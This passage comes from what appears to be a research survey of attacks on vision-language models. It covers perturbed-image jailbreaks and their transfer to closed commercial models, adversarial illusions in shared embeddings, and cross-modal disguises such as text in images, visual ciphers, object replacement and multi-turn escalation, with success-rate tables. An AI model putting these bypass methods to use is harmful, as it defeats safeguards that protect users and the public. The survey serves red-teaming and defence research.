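The researchers also caution against reading LLaMA-Adapter V2's lower rate as a sign of safety, because that model was worse at understanding images. In a related test that supports this, they hid instructions in the embeddings of harmless-looking pictures, then made innocent requests, such as for a job cover letter. The hidden instruction changed the reply in 81% of tries on LLaVA and 42% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. An attack that relies on a picture's meaning works only if the model can understand that meaning, so better vision could make some models easier to attack.

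Both VLMs date from 2023. LLaVA used CLIP's encoder unchanged, so an attacker with a copy of CLIP had the exact network that would process the picture. Most current VLMs train the encoder further, so an attacker with only the original version has an approximation. But many developers publish the further-trained encoder, and attacks on it remain practical. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that computes gradients through the vision encoder alone. It used much less memory and time than an attack through the whole VLM and remained effective on several models.

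### Illusions across modalities

The same technique can move an input's embedding close to that of unrelated content in another modality. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) use the term "adversarial illusion" for a picture or sound that seems unchanged to a person but has an embedding close to that of an unrelated text. Their main target was ImageBind, an encoder that places images, text, sound and thermal images in one latent space. They paired each of 100 photos with a random label and used white-box access to move the photo's embedding towards the label's.

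| Photo and text, in ImageBind | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Photo with a random label | 0.09 |
| Photo with its true label | 0.29 |
| Photo perturbed by up to 1/255, with the random label | 0.57 |
| Photo perturbed by up to 16/255, with the random label | 0.96 |

Even the smallest perturbation brought a photo closer to a false label than ordinary photos are to their true ones. This is possible because contrastive training only needs true pairs to be modestly more similar than false ones. At the temperature of 0.07 used in the earlier example, the similarities of 0.29 for the true caption and 0.09 for a false one would already give the true caption about 17 times the weight. Training therefore does little to push true pairs much closer, and an attacker who maximises similarity directly can far exceed the similarity of natural pairs.

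The error carries over to any system that relies on these embeddings. A classifier that picked the nearest label chose the false one for 93% of photos at the smallest perturbation and for all of them at 16/255. An image generator given the altered embeddings drew the false subject 64% of the time, whereas it drew the right subject from unaltered photos only 42% of the time. Zhang, Jha and colleagues also aligned thermal images with a text about an armed criminal and had a language model, PandaGPT, describe them. GPT-4o judged 64% or 68% of the descriptions to involve something unsafe (the paper gives both figures), compared with none of the descriptions of the original images.

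The attack also works on sound, even though ImageBind never trained on pairs of sounds and texts and learned to connect them only through images paired with each. With a large enough perturbation, ImageBind's classifier gave every sound the attacker's label.

Illusions aimed at text worked on PandaGPT, while *Jailbreak in Pieces* found that its text targets almost always failed. The modality gap alone cannot explain the difference, because PandaGPT too was trained on its encoder's output for images, not text. The encoders and tasks also differed, and getting a model to describe a picture as dangerous is easier than getting it to answer a question it should refuse. These two studies do not establish how much protection the gap gives.

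ImageBind and PandaGPT are also from 2023, and later work on illusions still uses ImageBind. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) cut the attack's success on ImageBind to nearly zero by using generative models to rebuild each input first. Because they tested a defence, their result does not show how well illusions work on the encoders in current products.

### Small models and open weights

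The studies above that report the size of the open language models they attacked with white-box access used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, less than 2% of the 743 billion in GLM-5.2. Some recent work uses even older systems. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports that perturbed images nearly doubled the number of harmful responses in Florida International University's tests of BLIP-2, which was released in 2023. The researchers, Hadi Amini and Md Jueal Mia, are concerned with the small models that businesses run for routine tasks. The evidence is relevant to those models but is a poor guide to the strongest current systems.

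Whether a larger model is more robust depends on the attacker's access. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) cites a 2024 study of gradient attacks on several open VLMs, in which neither a larger language model nor higher image resolution made the system more robust. The resolution result fits the toy example, where more pixels gave the attacker more values to change. Wang and colleagues found that larger models tended to resist better, but they had built those attacks on two 7-billion-parameter models and then tried them on the larger ones. An attacker who cannot compute gradients on a large model has to rely on that kind of transfer.

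## When an attack built on one model works on another

The strongest commercial models are closed, meaning their developers do not publish the parameters. An attacker can still build an input using a surrogate model, whose parameters are available, and then try it on the closed model. If it works there too, the attack has transferred.

The evidence that perturbed images transfer between VLMs is mixed. Some make recent closed models describe a picture as something else more often than not. Images meant to make a model comply with harmful requests have transferred far less reliably, and in the largest test they barely transferred at all. Researchers had good reasons to expect transfer, because perturbed images built on one image classifier often fool another, and GCG, the 2023 text attack, produced strings on open language models that also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

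### The 2024 failures

That test comes from Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They used more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 that they built themselves. The models combined a few image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, or SigLIP with DINOv2) with language models such as Vicuna, Llama, Mistral and Gemma, so the researchers could compare models that shared one part and differed in another. Each attack looked for a single image that would draw harmful answers to many different requests, by minimising

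L(image) = −Σ_n Σ_m log p_m(reply_n | request_n, image)

Here n indexes the requests paired with harmful replies, and m indexes the models under attack. Claude 3 Opus then scored how harmful and how useful the models' answers were.

Schaeffer and colleagues built a separate attack image for each of 30 VLMs. The image always jailbroke the model it targeted, whether or not the language model inside had received safety training. It had little or no effect on any other VLM, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. They then built one image for each of three different groups of eight VLMs, optimising it against all eight at once, which is a standard way to improve transfer. Each image jailbroke all eight of its targets, even on requests it had not been tuned on, but it did not work on any VLM outside the group. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many optimisation steps as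 jailbreaking one.

In these tests, attacks transferred only between near-copies of a model. Four of the VLMs started from the same encoder, language model and untrained connector, and differed only in how much extra training data they received. An image built on the one with the least extra data raised the judged harmfulness of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Images also transferred in part to later versions of the same model, but the effect faded with further training. After three passes through the training data instead of one, the harmfulness score was about 40% with the attack and roughly 30% without it.

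Some developers train a VLM's connector alone before training it together with the language model, while others train both together from the start. Attacks did not transfer between two VLMs that differed only in this respect. Schaeffer and colleagues later built attack images using eight close relatives of each target. These images scored almost the maximum on most targets but failed on the model with two-stage training. The researchers infer that transfer depends heavily on how the encoder's output enters the language model. An attacker is unlikely to have eight close relatives of a closed commercial model.

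They also suggest that the attacks may fail because images give the optimiser too much freedom. There are far more possible images than short texts, so the optimiser can find an image that exploits the peculiarities of all eight surrogates but doesn't work on a ninth model. If so, adding more surrogates would help less than restricting the kinds of image the attack may use.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not rule out transferable image jailbreaks, and they lacked the computing power to try more elaborate methods. The models they used date from 2024 or earlier, and some jailbreaks have since transferred to newer ones.

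### Making a closed model see something else

A different family of attacks has done much better on closed models. These attacks match embeddings, as *Jailbreak in Pieces* did, but use several public image encoders at once. To make a dog photo pass for a bicycle, the attacker solves:

minimise Σ_m D_m(f_m(x + δ), f_m(x_target)) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the dog photo and x_target is a photo of a bicycle. Each f_m is a surrogate encoder, and D_m measures the distance between its two embeddings. The attacker then asks a closed model to describe the dog photo.

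*FOA-Attack* (2025) improved on earlier versions by matching parts of the two pictures as well as the whole pictures. It sorts each picture's patch vectors into groups and pairs the most similar groups. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) extended it into an attack called IAU-FOA in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (multimodal large language models). IAU-FOA puts less weight on groups that have no good match. It also searches for changes that still work when brightness and colour vary, because a closed model may process pictures in ways the attacker cannot see.

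In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested IAU-FOA on five commercial models, using 1,000 pairs of photos and changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. MPCAttack was the strongest earlier attack they compared it with.

| Closed model | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
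| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 45.2% | 66.7% |

GPT-4o compared the model's descriptions of the altered photo and the target photo, and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. An attack counted as successful if the score was at least 0.5. This test is fairly loose, since two descriptions can pass by sharing a main subject while differing in the details. But the weakest attack in the study succeeded only 0.1% of the time on six other commercial models, so chance matches seem to be rare.

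These figures measure misdescription, not harmful compliance. As with the altered medical scans, the model has nothing to refuse, so the attack doesn't have to overcome safety training. A success rate of 66.7% does not mean that two out of three harmful requests would get past Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6. Misdescription could be one step in a jailbreak, but Jia and colleagues asked the models only for descriptions.

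Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that FOA-Attack succeeded 71.2% of the time on GPT-4o, from 2024, but 27.6% of the time on GPT-5.4. Their method, PRAF-Attack, reached 92.5% and 60.8% respectively. But on Claude, PRAF-Attack succeeded more often against version 4.7 (76.5%) than against 4.6 (69.2%).

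The success rate for FOA-Attack on GPT-5.4 seems solid. Jia and colleagues measured 29.6%, and Yuan, Mao and colleagues, a team with no FOA-Attack authors, measured 27.3%. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRA-Attack and tests it on 15 models. FRA-Attack filters fine-grained patterns out of the gradient, on the theory that they reflect the quirks of the surrogate. It succeeded 44.5% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6.

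### What models share and what they do not

Misdescription most likely transfers because image encoders trained on similar data learn similar concepts. If several encoders place a picture near "bicycle", an encoder the attacker has never seen probably will too. If so, an attack built on a single encoder should transfer poorly, because it can succeed by exploiting that encoder's quirks. Yuan and colleagues found this when they replaced their three surrogate encoders with one. FRA-Attack's success rate fell from 44.5% to 6% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 23% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8% to 14% on Gemini 3 Flash.

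The encoders seem to share concepts in their partly processed features as well as in their final output. PRAF-Attack also matches vectors from intermediate layers, choosing layers where the change that helps one encoder agrees with the change that helps the group. When Wang and colleagues removed this step, average success across five models fell from 81.4% to 62.8%, and success on GPT-5.4 fell from 69% to 36%.

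Letting a model reason before it answers made little difference. With extended reasoning, FRA-Attack's success rate fell from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4. Yuan and colleagues infer that the damage happens during perception, before reasoning begins. That seems right for a request to describe a picture, where the model has little to reason from except what it perceived.

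For jailbreaks, the best-developed explanation comes from Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal vectors. Let a network compute

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is its internal vector for the input x, and w turns that vector into an output. Now take a second network that rotates every internal vector and adjusts w to compensate. The two networks give the same output for every input, so any change to x affects both equally.

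Adding a change δ directly to the internal vector is another matter. It shifts the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q is a rotation. If w and δ are both (1, 0) and Q is a quarter turn, the first output moves by 1 and the second does not move at all. With more dimensions, a random rotation nearly always spoils the attack. For the most effective δ of a given size, the average strength of the effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is about

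√(2 / (πH))

where H is the number of dimensions. For H = 4,096 this is 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to go the wrong way as the right one. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so the calculation only illustrates the idea.

Their term for the second kind, "representation-space attack", is easy to confuse with "latent-space attack" as defined earlier. In their basic sense, a representation-space attack changes the internal vectors directly, without going through the input. They also include image jailbreaks, although the attacker edits only pixels, because they regard text as the real input to the language model in a VLM and a picture as a set of vectors inserted from outside.

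Several of their experiments support the account. They used GCG to build text attacks on pairs of VLMs from the same collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, and tried them on 14 others. Some of these attacks succeeded every time on a new model, though a single attack's success rate could range from 0% to 100% across models. They also tuned vectors that were placed directly before a language model's input. These rarely worked on an independently developed model, but often worked on versions of the same Llama model that had been further trained in different ways. The internal vectors of those versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

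The experiments on image vectors suggest that the connector prevents transfer. Just after the connector, no two VLMs represented the same pictures in similar ways. By the last layer, VLMs built on the same language model represented them very similarly again. When Gupta and colleagues skipped the encoder and connector and tuned the vectors that enter the language model, the attacks did transfer. This explanation is also consistent with the failed transfer with two-stage training, where the models started from identical parts but their connectors were trained differently.

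The distinction between inputs and internal vectors cannot fully explain which attacks transfer, however, because misdescription attacks also reach the language model as image vectors, and they transfer well. A plausible explanation is that every connector learns to pass on ordinary visual meanings, so a picture that several encoders represent as a bicycle arrives as a bicycle in each language model. Training does not teach connectors to handle the strange patterns that switch off refusals in one model in the same consistent way. No experiment described here tests this explanation directly.

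The connector may not be the only obstacle to transfer. Gupta and colleagues note that Rando and colleagues (2024) found no transfer between Chameleon models, which process images and text in one network without a separate connector. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these models also represent images too differently from one another for attacks to transfer, but they did not test this.

### Do the 2026 jailbreaks overturn the 2024 result?

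Newer results show that the 2024 failure to transfer attacks between models is not a general rule, at least for small open models. The method that failed in 2024 still fails, and the newer successes come from changing the attack or giving the attacker more help.

The closest thing to a retest is UltraBreak, the universal image that Cui and colleagues built on Qwen2-VL-7B alone. They constrained the optimiser, much as Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested, by requiring the image to keep working when rotated, resized or moved, and by penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Patterns resembling letters emerged in the image, and Cui and colleagues think these helped the attack transfer because many kinds of VLM learn to read text.

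On five open models other than the surrogate, UltraBreak raised the share of SafeBench requests fulfilled from 40.6% with no attack to 71.1%. The 2023 method from Qi and colleagues reached only 41.5%, so it again barely transferred on average. For three of the models, the table separates the effect of the image from that of UltraBreak's rewording of the request.

| SafeBench requests fulfilled | No attack | Rewording only | Rewording and image |
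|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.9% | 51.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.3% | 12.4% | 60.3% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 46.0% | 7.6% | 66.0% |

The image clearly transferred to Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V, both from 2025. GLM-4.1V comes from a different developer than the surrogate, so similarity between models of the same family does not explain its result. But the rewording alone made GLM-4.1V far less compliant, and the full attack scored only 20 points higher than no attack.

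Removing the restrictions on the image raised success on the surrogate from 81.6% to 89.8% but reduced success on Qwen2.5-VL from 60.3% to 27.3%. This is good evidence that too much freedom lets an attack overfit to its surrogate.

UltraBreak worked less well on closed models, with an average success rate of 32.3% across GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 20.0% for no attack. All three models are small, and Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests. They did not test the rewording without the image on these models, so some of the 12-point gain may have come from the text. Model size may also matter. Among Qwen2.5-VL models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, the attack generally transferred less well to the larger ones, although using a larger surrogate improved transfer.

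*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer to stronger closed models. The attack starts with two images that each jailbreak a surrogate model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and looks for a continuous path between them on which every image also works. A straight blend of the two images failed at 9 of 21 points, whereas the optimised path worked at all 21. The attack can then search the path for images that might also work on other models. It succeeded on 41.9% of requests to GPT-5.6 and 47.1% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17.3% and 19.7% for FigStep, which writes the request in a picture.

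For each target model, Zhang and colleagues trained two small classifiers of a kind that the attacker did not have in 2024. One predicts whether the target will answer, and the other whether the answer will be harmful. Training them requires the target's responses to earlier jailbreak images, but not its parameters. Much of the transfer depended on these classifiers. On the open model InternVL3.5-8B, success fell from 70.0% to 39.3% without the first and to 54.9% without the second. The images for GPT-5.6 and Gemini were also made for particular requests, while Schaeffer and colleagues wanted one image that would work for all requests.

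The results for the two closed models have no plain-text baseline, so they do not show how often GPT-5.6 or Gemini would have complied anyway. The test set also includes requests for financial, legal and health advice, which Cui and colleagues removed from SafeBench because models may differ in whether they treat them as harmful. Excluding those three topics would change the averages little, to 40.4% for GPT-5.6 and 46.8% for Gemini.

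An attack probably does not need feedback from the target model to succeed. Zhang and colleagues compared their attack, Jailbreak Connectivity, with FORCE, another 2026 method, which tries to keep an image from relying on features specific to the surrogate model. Using the same Qwen3-VL model as its surrogate, FORCE succeeded 66.1% of the time on InternVL3.5-8B and 74.6% on Gemma-3-12B, only about four points below Jailbreak Connectivity on each. In a separate test, plain text succeeded about 5% of the time on both models.

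Zhang and colleagues also made a universal image, which is closer to what the 2024 study attempted. It succeeded on an average of 34 out of 40 new requests with Qwen3-VL-8B and 22 with InternVL3.5-8B. They did not report testing it on GPT-5.6 or Gemini.

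## Harmful requests spread across text and pictures

Some attacks need no gradients, even from a surrogate, and rely only on the target model's ability to understand pictures. The image encoder works correctly in these attacks, and a person looking at the picture could usually work out the same meaning.

Take a harmless request, "How do I bake a lemon cake?" An attacker could move it out of the typed text in three ways:

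- **Writing.** The picture contains the words "baking a lemon cake", and the typed text asks for help with whatever the picture describes.
- **Scene.** The picture shows lemons, flour, eggs and a cake tin on a kitchen table, and the typed text asks how to make what the cook is planning.
- **Combination.** One picture pairs coloured shapes with words, and another shows a row of shapes. The request appears only when the model uses one picture to read the other.

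All three attacks are cross-modal because the typed text alone never reveals the request. Some are harder to filter than others. A program that extracts text from images would find plainly printed words, but it would miss the kitchen scene. Checking the two pictures of shapes separately would reveal nothing.

### FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and HADES

In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) recast each harmful question as a task to complete, wrote it in a picture, and typed a neutral request to finish the task. Across six open VLMs, 82.5% of questions got a harmful answer this way in at least one of five attempts, compared with 44.8% when the questions were simply typed. People judged the replies.

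The gain ranged from 1.8 to 78.8 percentage points, but the largest, for CogVLM, is misleading. CogVLM gave harmful answers to only 8.2% of the typed questions, mainly because it handled text without an image poorly and often replied that the image did not contain the information. A version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2 Chat, which had strong safety training, provides better evidence, as its rate of harmful answers rose from 23.8% to 82.6%.

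Some of the gain came from the new wording. Gong and colleagues separated the two effects on 50 questions, using LLaVA-1.5, CogVLM and the same version of MiniGPT-4.

| Model | Plain question, typed | FigStep's words, typed | Plain question, in a picture | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 32% | 60% | 0% | 92% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 18% | 30% | 26% | 90% |
| CogVLM | 10% | 0% | 4% | 82% |

On LLaVA-1.5, the wording added 28 points and the picture added another 32. But the model answered none of the plain questions when they appeared in a picture, so the picture alone was not enough to get an answer.

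In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) removed the key phrase from each of 1,680 questions and supplied it as a generated photo, as writing in an image, or as both. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the average attack success rate was 41.0% for typed questions, 45.4% with the photo, 71.5% with the writing and 72.1% with both. These averages include politics and legal, financial and health advice, where the model already answered at least 79% of the typed questions. For illegal activity, the corresponding rates were 5.3%, 22.7%, 79.4% and 77.3%. The written phrase accounted for most of the increase. Photos may have been less effective because the model could not tell which part of them mattered.

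*Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents HADES, an attack that combines a written keyword with a generated scene that another model has made more harmful over several rounds. HADES also adds an image computed with gradients, so only part of the attack is of the kind discussed here. It succeeded 90.3% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 71.6% on Gemini Pro Vision.

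Before building HADES, Li, Guo and colleagues tested how attaching a picture affected models' responses to harmful requests typed out in full. On LLaVA-1.5, the attack success rate was 26.1% with no picture, 54.1% with a blank one and 68.1% with a related harmful one. A blank picture raised Gemini Pro Vision's rate from 0% to 23.3%, but GPT-4V's fell slightly, from 4.8% to 3.9%. A blank picture cannot hide or convey a request, so its mere presence must have weakened refusals in some models.

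Adding a picture to a harmful request can also strengthen a model's refusals. In *PolyJailbreak* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues found that a blank picture raised the share of harmful requests LLaVA answered from 37.0% to 64.5%, but lowered Llama 3.2-Vision's from 24.3% to 15.0%. Every other picture they tried lowered Llama's share further. They still conclude that pictures amplify jailbreaks in both models, based on a total that appears to count a request as answered if any version of it worked. Adding more versions can raise this total but never lower it, so it is poor evidence about the effect of pictures.

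### How the older attacks fare on newer models

In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) repeated these attacks on six newer models. The table gives success rates, counting an attack as successful if any of five attempts worked. The three middle columns show results for the MM-SafetyBench pictures.

| Model | FigStep | Photo | Writing | Photo and writing | HADES |
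|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1% | 22.2% | 11.9% | 20.3% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.1% | 7.6% | 5.0% | 6.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.8% | 10.8% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.1% | 48.7% | 33.3% | 44.6% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.3% | 56.3% | 37.7% | 60.8% | 32.0% |

FigStep's average success rate is about 22%, compared with 82.5% in 2023, though the requests and judges differ. It still worked on nearly half the requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Qwen model. The order of the MM-SafetyBench pictures has also reversed, and the photo now succeeds more often than the writing on all six models. Developers may have trained their models against written requests, which are well known by now, or newer models may be better at working out what a photo stands for. The retest cannot separate these explanations.

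Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, allowed only one attempt for each of 313 requests. FigStep succeeded 0% of the time on GPT-4o, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13% on Qwen3-VL-8B, 29% on Gemma 3 4B and 73% on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. A similar attack, which mirrored the writing in the picture and gave a hint about how to read it, succeeded 81% of the time on GPT-4o and 2% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o's resistance to FigStep apparently did not extend to written requests in general.

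There is less evidence on models released since mid-2026. In the tests by Zhang, Hu and colleagues described earlier, FigStep succeeded on fewer than one in five requests to GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its success rate on Gemini was almost twice the rate Azulay and colleagues found for the same model, so differences in the requests and the judging can greatly affect the results.

### What the picture adds

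*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how much each part of an attack contributes. It gave 16 models 272 harmful requests in every combination of six kinds of wording and five kinds of relevant picture, with the instructions either typed or written in an image. GPT-5 judged all 261,120 replies, including its own.

Averaged over these models, typed instructions succeeded 50.7% of the time and instructions written in an image 40.6%. Misreading explains little of the difference, since the rates were 50.9% and 42.3% after the researchers excluded inputs that the models had misunderstood. Wording mattered much more, with a gap of over 40 percentage points between the most and least effective kinds.

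Relevant pictures raised the attack success rate from 34.8% with no picture to between 43.2% and 47.7%. Pictures of documents that appeared to authorise the request raised it most. A picture of an official permit, for example, can make a request look legitimate without hiding any of it. Blank images added only 2.2 percentage points, and noise or nature images added less than one, so the large effect that blank images had on some older models did not appear here.

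Chen and colleagues also checked whether a picture's meaning matters. GPT-4o answered 1.3% of their harmful requests when the requests came without a picture, 0% with an unrelated harmless picture, and 28.4% with an attack picture that spread parts of the request over many tiles. They also replaced the relevant scenes in the attack pictures with scenes made for other requests. This lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points on Qwen3-VL-8B but had no clear effect on the other four models in the main test.

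The tiled picture's padding and borders had a larger effect. Two versions that differed in these details had success rates 19 points apart on Gemma 3 4B. A published success rate may therefore depend on layout choices unrelated to how the attack is supposed to work.

### The same disguise in pictures and in text

When a disguised request in a picture gets past a model, the cause may be the picture or the disguise. To separate these causes, Azulay and colleagues built four picture attacks and compared them with text-only counterparts. They started with 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and replaced up to four telling words in each with placeholders. This left a harmless typed request, such as "How do I bake X?", and the model had to find the missing words elsewhere. The cipher attack was an exception because it encoded the whole request.

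In the **visual cipher**, one picture is a key showing which word each symbol stands for, and another picture writes the request in those symbols. The text version uses made-up words instead of symbols, with a typed key.

**Object replacement** swaps the object that reveals what a scene is about for a harmless one. In the cake example, a banana topped with candles might sit on a cake stand, surrounded by party guests. The text version replaces the revealing word in each sentence with a harmless one.

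**Word replacement** does the same to a word on a book cover, poster or sign, and the rest of the design suggests the original word. It has the same text counterpart as object replacement.

In **analogy riddles**, the missing word is the answer to a puzzle, such as "Grapes become wine, milk becomes cheese, and batter becomes what?" The puzzle can use words or drawings, and each part is harmless.

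Three language models graded each reply as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance. The final grade was the majority's choice, or the lowest grade given if there was no majority. All three judges agreed in 84.3% of 3,975 evaluations, and only 24 of the 624 disagreements were between refusal and compliance. Two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were also among the models being tested. The main results count only full compliance, but an appendix on word replacement also counts partial compliance, so the rates for that attack may be based on a looser standard.

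The table gives the share of requests for which at least one of five attempts succeeded. For riddles, success meant that at least one combination of the candidate puzzles worked.

| Model | Cipher, text | Cipher, picture | Replacement, text | Object replaced | Word replaced | Riddle, text | Riddle, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% | 40.9% | 8.1% | 4.1% | 12.9% | 39.6% | 13.8% |
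| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 97.5% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 32.8% | 67.9% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% | 14.5% | 19.0% | 45.6% | 48.6% | not reported | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 8.2% | 16.9% | 11.5% | 14.4% | 24.5% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% | 86.2% | 29.5% | 35.6% | 51.5% | 51.6% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% | 87.4% | 39.0% | 41.1% | 58.1% | 62.3% | 38.4% |

Azulay and colleagues see these results as evidence of an alignment gap, meaning that a model's safety behaviour differs when the same request is given in different modalities. The clearest example is the cipher attack on Claude Haiku 4.5, which succeeded 40.9% of the time when given as pictures and 10.7% when given as text. Nearly half of that gap came from cybercrime, where successes rose from 2 of 33 requests as text to 24 as pictures. For misinformation, the rate was 33.3% in both forms.

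The cipher is also the cleanest comparison, because its two versions follow the same procedure and differ only in modality. But on the other five models, the difference was small. The picture version's success rate was eight points higher on Gemini 3 Flash, which answered most requests in either form. On GPT-5.2, the rates of 8.2% and 5.7% represent 13 and 9 of 159 requests, and 11 of the 13 concerned misinformation. The text version worked on one more request than the picture version on each of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B.

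Other attacks worked better as text. Riddles succeeded more often as text than as pictures on all five models tested with both, by 11 to 26 percentage points. On Gemini 3 Flash, replacing words in sentences succeeded 58.8% of the time, compared with 52.0% for replacing objects in scenes and 32.8% for replacing words in pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the same developer, showed the opposite pattern, with 19.0% for sentences and over 45% for either kind of picture.

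The picture version of the attack worked better in 11 of the table's 23 comparisons, and the text version in 12. Some models have a large alignment gap for some attacks, but the results do not show that models are generally weaker against pictures than against text. Text disguises also defeated many of these models, so part of the problem is recognising a harmful request in any unfamiliar form.

### When the model misses the meaning

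A model can fail to answer a harmful request because it refuses or because it doesn't work out what the request is. Azulay and colleagues warn that many of their attacks failed for the second reason, so these attacks may become more effective as visual reasoning improves, even if the models' willingness to comply doesn't change.

Across all attempts, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the text version of the cipher 95.2% of the time and the picture version 45.8%. It also misunderstood 37.2% of the picture attempts, compared with 0.6% of the text attempts. Refusals therefore fell much more than the attack's success rate suggests, because the model's poor understanding prevented some of the harm.

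For riddles, we can roughly check the prediction by leaving out replies in which the model misunderstood the riddle. Of the remaining replies from Qwen3-VL-235B, 56% complied fully with the picture version and 55% with the text version, so misunderstanding could explain that model's whole gap. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures are 17% and 35%, so better vision alone might not bring its picture rate up to its text rate. The check is rough because the riddles a model solves may differ from those it doesn't, and because a model can refuse without having solved the riddle.

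More capable models may also be better at recognising harm. GPT-5.2 resisted most of these attacks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted the cipher far better than Gemini 3 Flash did. But progress can be uneven, as the two replacement attacks show. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more vulnerable than Gemini 3 Flash to replaced words in pictures.

Azulay and colleagues also examined the internal activations of two smaller Qwen models. In one, replacing the dangerous object in a picture with a harmless one weakened activity along the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations whose strength tracks whether it refuses. In the other, words for the original object remained detectable in later layers after the replacement. They suggest that the model may infer the dangerous meaning without triggering a refusal, but they describe these tests as preliminary.

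A successful attack usually produces a plainly written harmful answer, however the request arrives. Azulay and colleagues therefore tried a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters, which reads the reply and ignores the pictures. It flagged most of the compliant replies to the visual cipher and rarely flagged refusals. The judges may have wrongly graded some of the replies it missed as compliant. The result is encouraging for such a small classifier, but it covers only the cipher, and the attack did not try to disguise the answer.

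### Automated attacks, conversations and video

The attacks above all follow a fixed procedure, whereas PolyJailbreak adapts its methods to the target. It has a library of ways to change the text or picture and add pressure to comply. A reinforcement learning system tries combinations of these, learns from the target's replies, and stops when one succeeds or it reaches its step limit. Wang, Li and colleagues report success rates above 95% on commercial models including GPT-4o and Gemini, but they count a partial answer as a success if it gives useful information.

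*A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a planner combines methods for text and images, and reports an average success rate of 95.5% on five models. Both systems alter the text and the picture together, so these rates do not show how much the picture contributed. The results suggest that a model's resistance to one fixed attack, such as FigStep, poorly predicts its resistance to an attacker who can keep changing methods.

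Spreading a request over a conversation can also make an attack more likely to succeed. In *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Das, Jawad and colleagues (2026) used pictures from MM-SafetyBench and moved over three turns from an innocent question about the picture to the harmful request in its caption. On all five models, the success rate was higher in the third turn than in the second, reaching 77.3% on GPT-4o, 82.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 91.5% on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6. The test was fairly lenient, because two language models scored each reply and the higher score counted. Single-turn attacks based on MM-SafetyBench and FigStep reached only 12.3% and 19.8% on GPT-4o. This suggests that the conversation helped, but there was no text-only version of it to show whether the picture helped too. The models were also older than those in the cipher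 and riddle tests, and the attack was not tried on the newer ones.

Video would let an attacker spread a request over time as well as across modalities, with each frame harmless by itself. Azulay and colleagues tested only still images and left video to future work. The experiments with surgical clips discussed earlier tested prompt injection, with the whole instruction visible at once. They do not show whether a model would piece together a harmful request from separate frames, or whether it would refuse if it did.

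## Attacks through speech and other sound

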